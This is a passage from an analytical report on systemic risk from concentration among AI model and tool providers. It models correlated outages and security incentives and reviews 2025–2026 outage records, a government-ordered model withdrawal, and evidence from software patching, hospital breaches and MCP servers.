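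If a tenth of each provider's failures are shared, the pair does far worse. Shared failures stop both providers 0.1% of the time. Their separate failures, at 0.9% each, coincide 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.008%, of the time. At least one provider is then available about 99.9% of the time, which leaves more than nine hours of downtime a year. Adding a third provider exposed to the same shared failures would remove only about 0.008%. Halving the shared fraction to a twentieth would cut downtime by almost half, to about 0.06%. A company with one good backup should therefore look for what its two suppliers have in common before it pays for a third. The amount that rival models have in common has to be measured.

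Many tasks run in series, which means every supplier has to work. The invoice task from the start of the report might need an application, a model, a tool server, a cloud host and a payment system. If five different companies supply these, each available 99% of the time and independent of the rest, the task can run

0.99⁵ = 95.1%

of the time. To bring that up to 99%, each supplier would need to be available 99.8% of the time.

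Correlation has the opposite effect when a task needs every supplier to be working. If the five suppliers always failed at the same moments, the task would be available 99% of the time, because the outages would overlap. A shared cloud host therefore helps a company that needs two providers at once, although it hurts a company that wants one to back up the other. Concentration can also help in this way even if large providers are no more reliable than small ones. If one company with 99% availability supplied all five parts, the task's availability would be about four percentage points higher than with five suppliers that fail independently.

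A firm could instead keep two suppliers for every step. If the suppliers in each pair fail independently, the five-step task would be available 99.95% of the time. If they share a tenth of their failures, it would be available about 99.5% of the time. But this requires ten suppliers instead of five, plus software to switch between them, which must also work for the task to finish. Backups are also easier to arrange for models than for tools. Two models can read the same invoice, but the delivery record may exist in only one company's database and the money in only one bank. Adding model providers can therefore give an agent alternatives in cases where adding tool providers would only increase the number of things that have to work.

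Series dependence affects security too, and it also weakens the incentive to invest in it. Böhme and colleagues give an example of two connected firms, where an attacker who gets into one can reach the other. Each firm chooses between low and high spending on security. In the fully connected case, the payoffs are −1 each if both spend little and −0.75 each if both spend more. If only one spends more, it gets −1.5 and the other gets −0.5. Each firm does better by spending little whatever the other does, so both end up at −1. A single owner of both systems would choose the higher spending because it would receive the whole benefit. For the same reason, a chain of five independent tool providers could be less secure than its parts would suggest, unless customers or contracts require each provider to spend more.

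### When sensible choices make everyone fail together

The owner of a single agent has no reason to consider how many other agents fail at the same time. Given a choice between a provider with 1% downtime and one with 0.5%, the owner picks the second. If all 1,000 owners do so, each halves their expected interruption, but the squared harm rises from 1,090 to 5,000.

*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale et al., 2011) studies this kind of conflict in banking. A bank lowers its own chance of failure by spreading its money over many assets. But a regulator who cares most about avoiding several bank failures at once may want assets distributed across banks differently from how each bank would choose.

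Suppose there are two banks and two assets. Each asset has a 4% chance of losing 15% of its value in a year and a 1% chance of losing 40%, independently of the other. A bank fails if it loses more than 10% of the value of its holdings. If each bank holds a different asset, each has a 5% chance of failing, and there is a 0.25% chance that both fail in the same year.

If both banks instead split their money evenly between the two assets, a 15% loss on one asset costs them only 7.5%, which they survive. They fail if either asset loses 40%, which has a 1.99% chance, or if both lose 15%, which has a 0.16% chance. Each bank's chance of failing falls from 5% to 2.15%. But the banks now hold the same assets, so they always fail together, and the chance that both fail rises from 0.25% to 2.15%.

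Whether splitting benefits society again depends on how quickly harm grows with the number of failed banks. Splitting lowers average harm from 0.105 to 0.086 if harm grows with the square of that number, but raises it from 0.115 to 0.172 if harm grows with the cube.

A working backup avoids this problem. Suppose one company runs on provider X with Y in reserve, and another runs on Y with X in reserve. Each company is down far less than it would be with a single provider, and the two stop together no more often, because that still happens only when both providers are down. This assumes that either provider can carry the extra load. The banking problem returns when a company divides its work among providers and can't function without all of them. A firm that needs agents on three providers, each down 1% of the time, stops about 3% of the time, and every firm built the same way stops at the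 same time.

### Losses with heavy tails

The number of agents that can stop has an upper limit, but the damage from each failure may vary much more widely. One fault might delay a few refunds, while another might send a year's payments to a thief. Statisticians call losses heavy-tailed when very large ones are rare but still much more common than a bell curve would predict.

Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2011), in *Diversification disasters*, modelled financial firms that share risks with one another. Sharing can be the best choice for each firm and still be bad for society, and how bad depends critically on how the losses are distributed. In their model, society does best with less sharing and a lower chance of a massive collapse.

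The effect of heavy tails is easiest to see when the chance of a loss larger than *x* falls in proportion to *x*⁻ᵅ. A small α means a heavy tail. Suppose a company splits its exposure equally among *n* independent sources of such losses. One source now has to produce a loss *n* times as large to do the same damage, but there are *n* sources that might do it. The chance of an extreme total loss changes by a factor of about

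*n* × *n*⁻ᵅ = *n*¹⁻ᵅ

Splitting makes an extreme loss less likely only if the tail exponent α is above 1. Below that, the tail is so heavy that the losses have no finite average. A ten-way split cuts the chance of an extreme loss to a tenth when α = 2, but roughly triples it when α = 0.5.

In *The limits of diversification when losses may be large*, Ibragimov and Walden found that results similar to those in the second case hold even when losses have an upper limit, as any company's do, provided the range of possible losses is wide enough. They measured risk by value at risk, the loss that a firm exceeds only with some small chosen probability.

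The nearest evidence on how extreme losses from AI agents could be comes from ordinary cyber incidents. Böhme and colleagues cite research by Biener, Eling and Wirfs on 994 such incidents between 1971 and 2009. The median loss was $1.9 million, the mean was $40.5 million and the largest was $13.3 billion, so a few very large losses account for much of the total. Even so, the cyber losses had shorter tails than the other operational losses in the same database. Other studies have found heavy tails, but more in the number of records exposed in a breach than in the money lost. This evidence doesn't establish that cyber losses are extreme enough for splitting to backfire, and losses from agents that can move money by themselves may follow a different pattern.

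Heavy-tailed losses don't consistently favor either concentrating work with one provider or spreading it across several. They make a disaster at a single hub more worrying, but they also mean that each extra provider with access to a company's accounts is another possible source of disaster. Splitting the work reduces the damage only if it also limits what each provider can reach. If ten providers each have full access to the same bank account, a thief who compromises any one of them can take all the money.

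### Correlation within a company and across companies

A single number for correlation doesn't show which agents fail together. Böhme and Kataria (2006), in *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, distinguished internal correlation, among the systems inside one firm, from global correlation, across firms. An attack by a dishonest employee can disable much of one firm's network and leave every other firm untouched, so its internal correlation is high and its global correlation is low. For a worm that exploits a flaw in Windows, both are high. Internal correlation affects whether a firm wants insurance, and global correlation affects what an insurer has to charge.

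The harm from a provider failure also depends on how each company spreads its agents over providers. Suppose the 1,000 agents belong to 100 companies with ten agents each, and ten providers serve 100 agents each. If every company uses one provider, a provider failure stops all ten agents at each of ten companies. If every company puts one agent on each provider, the same failure stops one agent at each of 100 companies. The squared-harm score is the same in both cases because 100 agents are down, but most companies can manage for a day with nine agents out of ten. The exception is a company whose ten agents do successive steps of one process, because it stops completely when any of them does. If all 100 companies work that way, a provider failure stops ten companies when each company uses one provider, and all 100 when each spreads its agents over the ten providers.

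Böhme and Kataria also tried to measure correlation, which earlier writers had mostly assumed. They used honeypots, which are decoy computers that attract and record attacks, and found that attack activity at 35 sensors around the world tended to rise together. But the sensors recorded attempted attacks, which cause losses only if the target is vulnerable and its defences fail, so the correlation between sensors can't be used as a value of ρ for outages at AI providers.

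### The values nobody knows for AI

The model needs at least four inputs: how often providers of different sizes fail, how strongly their failures are correlated, how harm grows with the number of agents down, and how many agents have a working backup. The first can be roughly estimated from outage records, but the other three are largely unknown. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers build a shared database of AI incidents and formal models of accumulated losses, covering shared suppliers and failures that emerge among interacting agents.

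Correlation is particularly hard to estimate. Böhme and colleagues note that measuring how losses move together takes more data than measuring their average, and that the links between real systems are probably too uneven for one number to describe. A year or two of good records should be enough to tell independent everyday outages from correlated ones. With 1% downtime each, two independent providers would be down together for less than an hour a year, and two with a correlation of 0.3 for about 27 hours. Rare shared failures are harder to detect. An event that stops every provider for four days once a decade takes up 0.11% of the time, which is as much as all the downtime allowed to the single provider when harm is squared and its rivals fail independently. Three years of records would have about a 73% chance of containing no such event.

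Old records also lose value quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so insurers' models are based on systems that customers have already replaced. As agents take on longer and more consequential work, outages may cause steeper harm even if they stay as frequent as they are now.

Deliberate attacks don't have a fixed frequency. As Böhme and colleagues explain, random failure is a fair approximation for criminals who try the same trick on everybody, but an attacker who chooses one target and adapts to its defences has to be modelled with game theory or a worst-case estimate. The large provider's 0.5% might hold for years of accidents but be of little use for estimating the risk from a capable attacker who decides that 1,000 agents are worth the effort and 100 are not.

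## What have AI service outages shown so far?

The worked examples in the previous section assumed that a small provider is down 1% of the time and a large one 0.5%. Large providers publish their own availability figures. In early September 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had been available 99.64% of the time over the previous 90 days, and its API 99.94%. Anthropic reported 99.4% for claude.ai, its Claude website, and 99.5% for its API. That comes to about eight hours of downtime for ChatGPT, a little over one for OpenAI's API, 13 for claude.ai and 11 for Anthropic's API.

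The companies calculate these percentages themselves, averaging over all their models and customers, so someone who relies on one model may have had a much worse quarter. Errors can also be missing from the averages entirely. OpenAI listed Codex, its coding agent, at 100% for a period in which it reported errors in Codex on 23 July, 25 July and 3 September.

### Incidents on the status pages

Providers also post individual incidents, including minor ones. IsDown, a company that tracks these posts, counted them in its *AI systems status report January 2026* (2026) and *AI systems status report February 2026* (2026). Dividing the hours in each month by the number of incidents gives the average time between the starts of consecutive incidents.

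| | Incidents | Average time between starts | Average length | Total incident time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January | 24 | 31 hours | 3.7 hours | 89 hours |
| OpenAI, January | 14 | 53 hours | 3.2 hours | 45 hours |
| Anthropic, February | 55 | 12 hours | 5.1 hours | 282 hours |
| OpenAI, February | 23 | 29 hours | 3.5 hours | 80 hours |

A few long incidents pull up the average length. In January the typical incident at either company lasted between 30 and 60 minutes.

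Incident time is much longer than downtime. According to Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026), Anthropic reported about 99.05% availability for the Claude API over the 90 days to late April, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. Anthropic's incidents in February alone add up to 14 times that. During most incidents the service keeps running for most people, and OpenAI classed 22 of its 23 February incidents as minor.

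Providers have incidents open so much of the time that two providers' incidents will often overlap by chance. In February, OpenAI had an incident open about 12% of the time and Anthropic about 42%. If their incidents were independent, both companies would have one open about 5% of the time, or about 34 hours in the month. The figure is lower if some of a company's own incidents overlapped. Incidents at both companies on the same afternoon are therefore very weak evidence of a common cause.

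### Counting complaints

Ookla uses a different measure, based on the reports people submit to its Downdetector service when they find that something isn't working. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes Ookla's analysis of 3.72 million American reports about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and two cloud platforms. The reports span 471 days, from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. Ookla counted a "high-signal disruption day" whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports.

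The four AI services had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two. ChatGPT had four of the five days with the most reports, including about 68,000 on 2 December 2025, but its median number of reports was lower in April 2026 than a year earlier. Ookla interprets this as ChatGPT becoming more reliable while its use grew. Some of the disruption came from failures in the underlying cloud services, including Amazon's and Microsoft's within ten days of each other in October 2025.

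Claude's 39 days of major disruption make up 43% of the quarter, and Ookla's definition probably accounts for many of them. Claude received almost no reports until mid-July 2025, so about 195 of the 471 days were close to zero. If those were its quietest days, the median for the whole period is lower than about 85% of the days since. Ookla was in effect comparing early 2026 with a slow day from a time when far fewer people used Claude. If the number of users had grown fivefold by early 2026, a day would count as a major disruption when each user was only a little over twice as likely to complain. ChatGPT already had a large audience at the start, so its threshold was much harder to reach.

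The number of complaints also depends on how many people notice an outage. nocode.tech's *User-reported AI disruptions surged 85% in a year* notes that the data cover only the United States and don't measure uptime or how long an outage lasted. When ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed on 3 September 2026, ChatGPT had the shortest outage, but its reports peaked at more than 35,000, compared with about 1,400 for Claude and about 1,200 for Grok. Agents running unattended don't report errors to Downdetector either. The rise from six days to 51 shows that many more people now notice when an AI service fails, but it is almost useless as a measure of how much less reliable the services became.

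### What breaks and what restores service

Two studies of Microsoft's internal records identify causes of incidents, which complaints can't show. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, collected incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 and read the most serious ones by hand. Infrastructure problems such as worn-out chips and network faults caused 27% of them, wrong or conflicting settings 25%, code bugs 22%, customer misuse 14% and operator mistakes 13%.

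*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examines more narrowly the systems that run models for customers. It classifies all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025. In 60% of them, the fault lay in the inference engine, the software that loads a model and carries out requests. Most of these failures were requests that timed out or machines that ran out of memory or computing power. Together, these two problems accounted for about 40% of all the incidents. Both tend to occur when demand is close to capacity.

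Engineers rarely restored service by repairing the underlying fault. In nearly half of the 156 cases, they only watched until the problem passed. They changed code or settings in 28%, added capacity in 10%, restarted machines in 9% and sent traffic elsewhere in 4%. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern. New code fixed 8% of incidents, and a switch to healthy machines fixed 3%. These studies can't show how often rerouting succeeds, because when it works well, the failure may never become serious enough to be recorded. The low rerouting figures may therefore understate how well a large provider can route around its own failures.

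Most of Microsoft's incidents were also small, with 150 of the 156 affecting a single endpoint, the address at which customers reach one deployed model. A provider is therefore quite unlike a node in the network models, which either works or fails completely.

OpenAI's incident reports show how one fault can spread across products. On 2 June 2026, according to OpenAI (2026), a new configuration made an internal service repeatedly open connections to a back end shared by several products. The API slowed down, ChatGPT users couldn't log in, and Codex turned customers away with a message that they had made too many requests. OpenAI also reported that on 25 July an incompatible configuration cut off the login service for ChatGPT, Codex and the API. Engineers reversed the change within an hour, but a bug in the deployment system let an automated process reinstall the configuration, which caused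 a second outage. Different models don't protect customers who reach all of them through the same login, so running several model families is less reassuring than Trout and colleagues suggest.

Two days earlier, on 23 July, OpenAI had an outage that it traced to failed network maintenance at an outside infrastructure provider. It traced a second wave of errors to that provider's automatic defences against attack. OpenAI did not name the provider. Microsoft has published a report on an incident that day in the West US region of its Azure cloud.

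In the Microsoft research, AI incidents took 72% longer to resolve on average than incidents in the company's other cloud services (1.12 against 0.65, in a unit Microsoft doesn't disclose). People, rather than automatic monitors, first noticed 38% of the AI incidents and 14% of the others, and the AI monitors raised false alarms almost three times as often. Microsoft's size can't explain the difference, because the same company runs both groups of services with the same money and cloud experience. Chen and colleagues point to the immaturity of the AI services. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of software.

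Recovery could still be slow in 2025. Ranganathan and colleagues report that a quarter of the serious incidents in April took more than about 32 hours to bring under control, and a quarter of those in May took more than 49 hours. Over the three months, the system's text output rose by 27%.

### 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, US time, three rival model providers went down within an hour and a half of each other. Times below are in UTC.

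| Service | Errors began | Errors ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (several models) | about 13:23 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | about 17:07 | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 15:17, then a second period of errors until 16:55 | A routing error |

Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives all three explanations, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* gives the starting times for Claude and Grok. Google reported no Gemini outage, though Tauschek (2026), in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, mentions that outside monitoring detected a brief rise in failures of its API. Cursor, a coding agent, also went down, and 9to5Google reported that it blamed the failures of Grok and Claude. Offering models from several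 companies evidently did not give Cursor working failover.

A shared data centre is the best-supported explanation for two of the three outages. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" as well as to Grok's users. Anthropic, one of those partners, pays $1.25 billion a month for computing at two sites, Colossus and Colossus II, under agreements described in SpaceX's share prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). Claude and Grok also began to fail within minutes of each other.

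The link between the two incidents remains unproven. SpaceXAI did not say which of its buildings failed, and *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) describes three separate campuses in Memphis. Anthropic did not say whose infrastructure was at fault, although six days earlier it had openly blamed a cloud supplier for a different problem. The fault affected only some Claude models. The loss of one site could explain this if Anthropic serves those models from there, but a software fault in those models would explain it equally well.

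What happened in Memphis does not obviously explain OpenAI's outage, which began more than an hour later. 9to5Google suggested a failure at Azure, since all three companies use it, but Notebookcheck found no entry for that day in Azure's incident history. Kelly (2026), in *‘AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on’*, reported that the big cloud companies had recorded no downtime and that Cloudflare denied being the cause.

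Kelly also reported the theory that people who had lost Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The order of events fits this theory, which describes the kind of cascade that Motter and Lai modelled. Anthropic receives 55% of enterprise spending on model APIs, so its customers could more than double the load on its rivals if they all switched at once. However, OpenAI's incident affected ChatGPT and Codex but not the API, where applications that switch automatically would have sent their requests. People switching coding agents by hand might have strained Codex, but OpenAI blamed routing and did not mention a surge in traffic.

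The simultaneous outage of ChatGPT and claude.ai on 3 September could have been a coincidence, although that is unlikely. If the two services fail independently, their reported availability implies that both are down 0.0036 × 0.006 of the time, or about three minutes every 90 days. On 3 September they were down together for at least 34 minutes, as much overlap as chance would produce in about three years. Coincidence is more likely if companies tend to release updates and reach peak demand during the same American working hours.

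Based on the same figures, the correlation between the two services would be roughly 0.05 if those 34 minutes were their only overlap in the 90 days, or roughly 0.15 if OpenAI's incident is counted until 16:55. Both estimates are well below the 0.3 in the earlier examples, even though the 90 days include a day that made the news because the failures coincided. Partial outages and unrecorded overlaps make the estimates very uncertain, but the availability record so far looks more like that of weakly linked providers than of providers that usually fail together.

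### Withdrawal by order

On 12 June 2026, customers lost access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable models, although both were working normally. The American government had ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using them. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not practically sort users by nationality on a shared service, so it switched both models off worldwide. As Anthropic understood it, the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Someone had published one for Fable 5 two days before the order.

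Anthropic's other models remained available, so an agent that used Fable 5 could switch to an older Claude model through the same account, provided its developer had tested that model on the same work. Few companies can have come to depend on Fable 5, which was only three days old. The harm would have been far greater if the order had covered a model that thousands of agents had used for a year.

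Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6633* (2026) lists both models among those with errors on 24 August, so access had returned by then. The models were still off when Stanciuc wrote on 15 June, so the withdrawal lasted between three days and ten weeks. Even three days is more than five times the total downtime that Anthropic reported for claude.ai over the 90 days to early September. An availability percentage would do little to help predict an event like this, and no amount of spare capacity or engineering skill could have ended it sooner.

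The withdrawal matters to the debate about concentration mainly because one order to one company affected every customer in the world at once. Large providers' reliability does not protect customers from such an order. If anything, large providers are more exposed to one, because a government worried about a capability will look first at the companies with the most capable models. A second supplier would have helped in June, when the order named only Anthropic's models. It might not help against an order to all American providers, which would include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A company that ran an open-weight model on its own machines would at least keep its copy.

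### Size, growth and reliability

The published figures do not show that bigger providers are consistently more reliable. ChatGPT received far more complaints than Claude on 3 September, which suggests it has a much larger audience, and it also has better availability. But Anthropic, which has the largest share of enterprise spending by Menlo Ventures' count, had about eight times as much API downtime as OpenAI over the same 90 days.

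Rapid growth fits both cases better than size does. Ookla describes Claude as the clearest example of "scale-up volatility", with nearly three times as many reports in March 2026 as in February. At Microsoft, the number of AI incidents rose almost tenfold after GPT-4 appeared and use grew rapidly. A provider facing such fast-rising demand has to keep adding machines and changing settings, and both Microsoft studies find that capacity and configuration problems are prominent.

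If growth is the problem, reliability should improve as capacity catches up. Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reported that in May 2026 Anthropic took over the entire capacity of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 NVIDIA chips. Anthropic's reported API availability then rose from 99.05% in the 90 days to late April to 99.5% in the 90 days to early September, which cut downtime by about half. Two readings are not enough to establish that the new machines caused the improvement. Growth also pushed Anthropic into a deal that may have made its outages more correlated with a rival's. Anthropic is now a tenant of a direct competitor, so a power cut in Memphis might stop two model providers at once. Either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice.

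If harm is proportional to the number of agents down, OpenAI's API (0.06% downtime), ChatGPT (0.36%) and claude.ai (0.6%) would each do clearly less harm than ten small providers that are each down 1% of the time. If harm instead grows with the square of an outage's size, the break-even points in the previous section imply that OpenAI's API would still do less harm, even if the small providers failed independently. ChatGPT would do less harm if the small providers' failures had a correlation of about 0.3, but not if they were independent, and claude.ai would do more harm in both cases.

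The 1% figure for small providers is still an assumption, and it can't be checked against the status pages. In January 2026, Cohere, DeepSeek, Replicate, xAI and Google (for Gemini) posted no incidents. It is hard to believe that nothing went wrong at any of them for a month. A company with few customers has fewer people to notice a fault and less pressure to admit to one, so a blank status page could mean that the provider is excellent or that it doesn't keep the page up to date.

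## Do dominant providers protect their services better?

A large provider has advantages in defending itself that network models usually leave out, because they treat a hub as no harder to attack than any other node. Much of the cost of security is fixed. A $20 million-a-year security team costs $500 per customer for a provider with 40,000 customers, and $20,000 per customer for one with 1,000. A large provider also sees more attacks, so it can detect a new attack on one customer and block it for the rest. And it has more reason to prevent a breach, because more of the affected systems are its own and it bears more of the harm.

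Dominance can also weaken a provider's motive to use those advantages. A provider with weak rivals can let its security get worse without losing much business, particularly if its customers have built their agents around its products and would find it expensive to leave. A dominant provider is also a more tempting target, because one successful attack reaches all its customers.

### When a single large defender helps

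Companies that depend on one another can all underspend on security, as in the earlier example of two connected firms. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, modelled the problem more generally. Each defender chooses an amount of effort *x*, pays *c* for each unit of it, and receives a value *v* if the system holds. The defender's expected payoff is

P(F) × *v* − *c* × *x*

where F is the combined effort of all the defenders and P(F) is the probability that the system holds. Effort can combine in three ways:

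- **Total effort:** F is the sum of everyone's effort. Several companies might each pay people to look for bugs in a library they all use.
- **Weakest link:** F is the smallest effort anyone makes. If five tool providers hold keys to the same bank account, a thief only has to break into the most careless one.
- **Best shot:** F is the largest effort anyone makes. If one company builds a good filter for malicious instructions and publishes it, everyone can use it.

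When security depends on the defenders' total effort or on the single best effort, only the defender with the most to gain relative to its costs does any work, and the others free-ride. When security depends on the weakest link, no defender benefits from doing more than the least willing one does.

Suppose the chance of a breach is e to the power −F, so that each unit of effort removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. A defender acting alone then adds effort until the chance of a breach falls to *c*/*v*. The table compares ten separate defenders, each with *v* = 1 and *c* = 0.1, with one owner of all ten systems. In the last row, *c* is instead 0.05 for nine of the defenders and 0.5 for the tenth.

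| How effort combines | Breach risk, ten defenders | Breach risk, one owner |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 10% | 1% |
| Best shot | 10% | 1% |
| Weakest link, equal costs | 10% | 10% |
| Weakest link, one high-cost defender | 50% | 9.5% |

The single owner does better in the first two rows because it receives the whole benefit of its effort. When security depends on the weakest link and costs are equal, the owner would have to pay for extra effort in all ten places to improve it, so it chooses the same level of security as the separate defenders. Merging then helps only if one of the ten is much worse at security than the rest, because the single owner will pay for effort that this defender would not have made.

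All of this assumes the owner bears the full harm from a breach. If it bears only a fifth, because its customers bear the rest and can't easily leave, the risk with total effort rises from 1% to 5%.

Varian also shows that when defenders' costs differ, adding defenders makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include both someone very good at the job and someone very bad at it. The case for fewer, larger suppliers is therefore strongest for tool providers with access to the same accounts. It is weaker for rival model providers that share no systems, since a breach at one doesn't expose the customers of another.

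When Varian adds an attacker to the game, the attacker pays *d* per unit of effort and gains *w* if the system fails. If the defender's *c*/*v* is lower than the attacker's *d*/*w*, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. If *c*/*v* is higher, the attacker keeps trying and the defender has to make as much effort as it can.

Suppose ten providers merge. The attacker's prize and the provider's loss from a successful attack both become ten times as large, so the merger alone favours neither side. It favours the attacker if the merged provider bears only part of the increased loss. For example, if the provider's ratio *c*/*v* is 0.10 and the attacker's ratio *d*/*w* is 0.15, an attack isn't worthwhile. If the prize grows tenfold and the provider's own loss only fivefold, the ratios become 0.02 and 0.015, and an attack becomes worthwhile. The provider could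 restore the balance if its size also made each unit of defence cheaper.

### The argument against Windows

The best-known case against a dominant supplier is *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* (2003), in which Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and five other security experts treated the "monoculture" in computing as a major threat to security. According to *The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017), they argued that users who rely on a single system are all open to the same attack, and that a dominant vendor's market power gives it less reason to provide good security.

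Two attacks in 2017 seemed to prove them right. WannaCry, whose victims included English hospitals, and NotPetya affected only computers running Windows, which had 87% of the desktop market. Jo accepts that the monoculture increased the number of potential victims, but points out that Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw two months before WannaCry struck. The patch protected only users who installed it, but Microsoft did not cause the delay in installation.

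NotPetya reached Ukrainian companies through a much less famous hub, the tax program M.E.Doc, which 90% of them used (Marti, 2024, *Competition and Cybercrime*). The program's maker faced some charges, which the authorities eventually dropped. A company can be a hub with far fewer resources than Microsoft, and a small firm whose MCP server becomes popular could be one too. Arguments about what large providers can afford don't apply to such suppliers.

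Marti also cites a later paper by Geer and different colleagues on how concentration affects threats, vulnerabilities and the impact of attacks. Marti reads its conclusions on all three as ambiguous.

### Does competition make vendors patch faster?

The claim about weak incentives is easier to test than the claim about monoculture, because researchers can measure how long vendors take to release patches. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) compared flaws that affected different numbers of vendors. They found that vendors patched faster when their rivals shared the flaw, and also when companies in other markets did.

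*Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (2005), an earlier version of the research, estimates the size of these effects. Competition led vendors to release patches 52 days earlier on average, because customers could compare a slow vendor with its rivals. Separately, vendors released patches about 24 days earlier because of the risk that another affected vendor would patch first and reveal the flaw to attackers.

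The same research also contains evidence in favor of large vendors. A product with 10% higher sales received its patch about 2.5 days sooner. If that relationship held over a wider range, doubling a product's sales would save about 18 days. A merger that doubled a vendor's sales but removed its only competitor could still leave customers waiting longer for patches.

Jo found that competition had the opposite effect among web browsers, where a patch arrived about five days sooner with one fewer competitor in the market. The data covered 586 flaws that three research programmes reported to browser makers between 2007 and 2016, and the makers took an average of 100 days to release a patch. In *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, Jo (2024) reached the same conclusion with data from 2009 to 2018.

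A simple model shows why fewer competitors might help. Browser makers give their product away and, in the model, compete only on security. If there are *n* of them and a fraction B of users would never switch, each maker's level of security is proportional to

√[(1 − B)(*n* − 1)] / *n*

A monopolist invests nothing in security, because it can't gain or lose users. Security is best with two providers, since each can win a large share of the market by improving. With ten, each offers 60% as much security as it would if there were two. Loyal users reduce security at every level of competition. If half of users would never switch providers, security is 29% lower than if all users were willing to switch.

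The browser data also fit the model's prediction about dominance. For a browser with at least 40% of the market, having fewer competitors did less to speed up patching, and may even have slowed it. But Internet Explorer accounted for 441 of the 586 flaws, so the findings depend heavily on how Microsoft behaved. Competition also had a minor effect compared with public disclosure. Patches arrived about 50 days sooner when the research programmes disclosed flaws on schedule.

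The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because Jo counted the competitors in one market, whereas Arora and colleagues counted the vendors that had to fix the same flaw. Three AI providers that all use one vulnerable library would be under pressure to fix it quickly, because the first to release a fix would draw attention to the other two. A weakness in only one company's model would not create this pressure. In Jo's model, a browser maker gains users by being more secure, but an AI provider may not gain many this way, because customers choose AI models mainly for what they can do.

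### Evidence from hospitals

Gaynor, Hydari and Telang (2012), in *Is Patient Data Better Protected in Competitive Healthcare Markets?*, compared about 200 data breaches at American hospitals between 2006 and 2011 with the concentration of the local hospital market. Across 380 urban areas, a rise of 0.01 in the HHI, a measure of market concentration, was associated with 5% fewer breaches, after controlling for population, income and total hospital beds. By their estimate, an area with four equally sized hospitals would have about a quarter fewer breaches than one with five. Breaches in concentrated areas were also smaller, exposing fewer records.

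The proposed explanation is that hospitals under competitive pressure spend money on what patients can see, such as comfortable rooms, and economise on data protection, which patients can't see. AI customers may be in a similar position, since they can compare two models' answers in minutes but can hardly inspect either company's defences.

However, a simpler explanation for the result is that areas with fewer hospitals have fewer organisations that can suffer a breach. Gaynor and colleagues allowed for the number of beds but not for the number of hospitals. When they looked instead at the risk to each hospital, which avoids this problem, the link with concentration was statistically significant in only the simplest of six versions of the analysis.

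Their study also concerns concentration among hospitals rather than their suppliers. Marti examined the companies that supply hospitals with electronic records, whose position is closer to that of AI providers, and matched breach reports with data on the software that about 4,200 hospitals used. A hospital's risk of a criminal breach was about 12.5% higher for each additional percentage point of its vendor's other customers that suffered one in a given year. The plausible range is wide, roughly 2% to 24%. Marti found no significant effect for breaches caused by mistakes, such as lost papers, or among hospitals that shared only a state or a purchasing group.

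That pattern suggests that criminals reuse an attack on hospitals that run the same software. It does not show that they prefer large vendors, because a small vendor with poor security would also have many customers breached in the same year.

Marti's findings on lock-in cast more doubt on the idea that customers discipline careless suppliers. About 38% of hospitals changed their records vendor at some point, but they were no more likely to switch after a breach, when they bought firewalls and encryption instead. The larger the leading vendor's market share in a state, the more likely hospitals there were to pick it as their first vendor. An agent's developer can probably replace a model more easily than a hospital can replace its records system, but may be unable to tell whether the new provider is safer.

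Sharing a system can also reduce risk. Wattal's *Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?* followed more than 3,000 hospitals from 2010 to 2015 and found that joining a health information exchange, a network for sharing patient records, cut the likelihood of a breach by 35%. Hospitals that joined also adopted more security software. Marti found that exchange members were more likely to suffer a criminal breach when other members had suffered one. These results are compatible because an exchange could make each hospital safer on average while making the remaining breaches more likely to occur together, the same trade-off a large AI provider offers its customers.

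### Tool servers behind one login

In the AI ecosystem, small, weakly defended suppliers are most common among tool providers. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali et al., 2025), a survey of MCP security, reports that many vendors leave securing a server to the people who install it, and that no central body is accountable. A hosting company can instead apply the same rule to every server it runs.

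Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, measured how much difference this makes, using two public directories of MCP servers that agents reach over the Internet. The sample included all 29 such servers in the official MCP registry and 150 from Smithery, a company that both lists and hosts servers. The Smithery servers comprised 50 of the most used, 50 from the middle of the rankings and 50 from much further down. Only 76 of the 179 servers accepted a connection, 20 from the official registry and 56 from Smithery.

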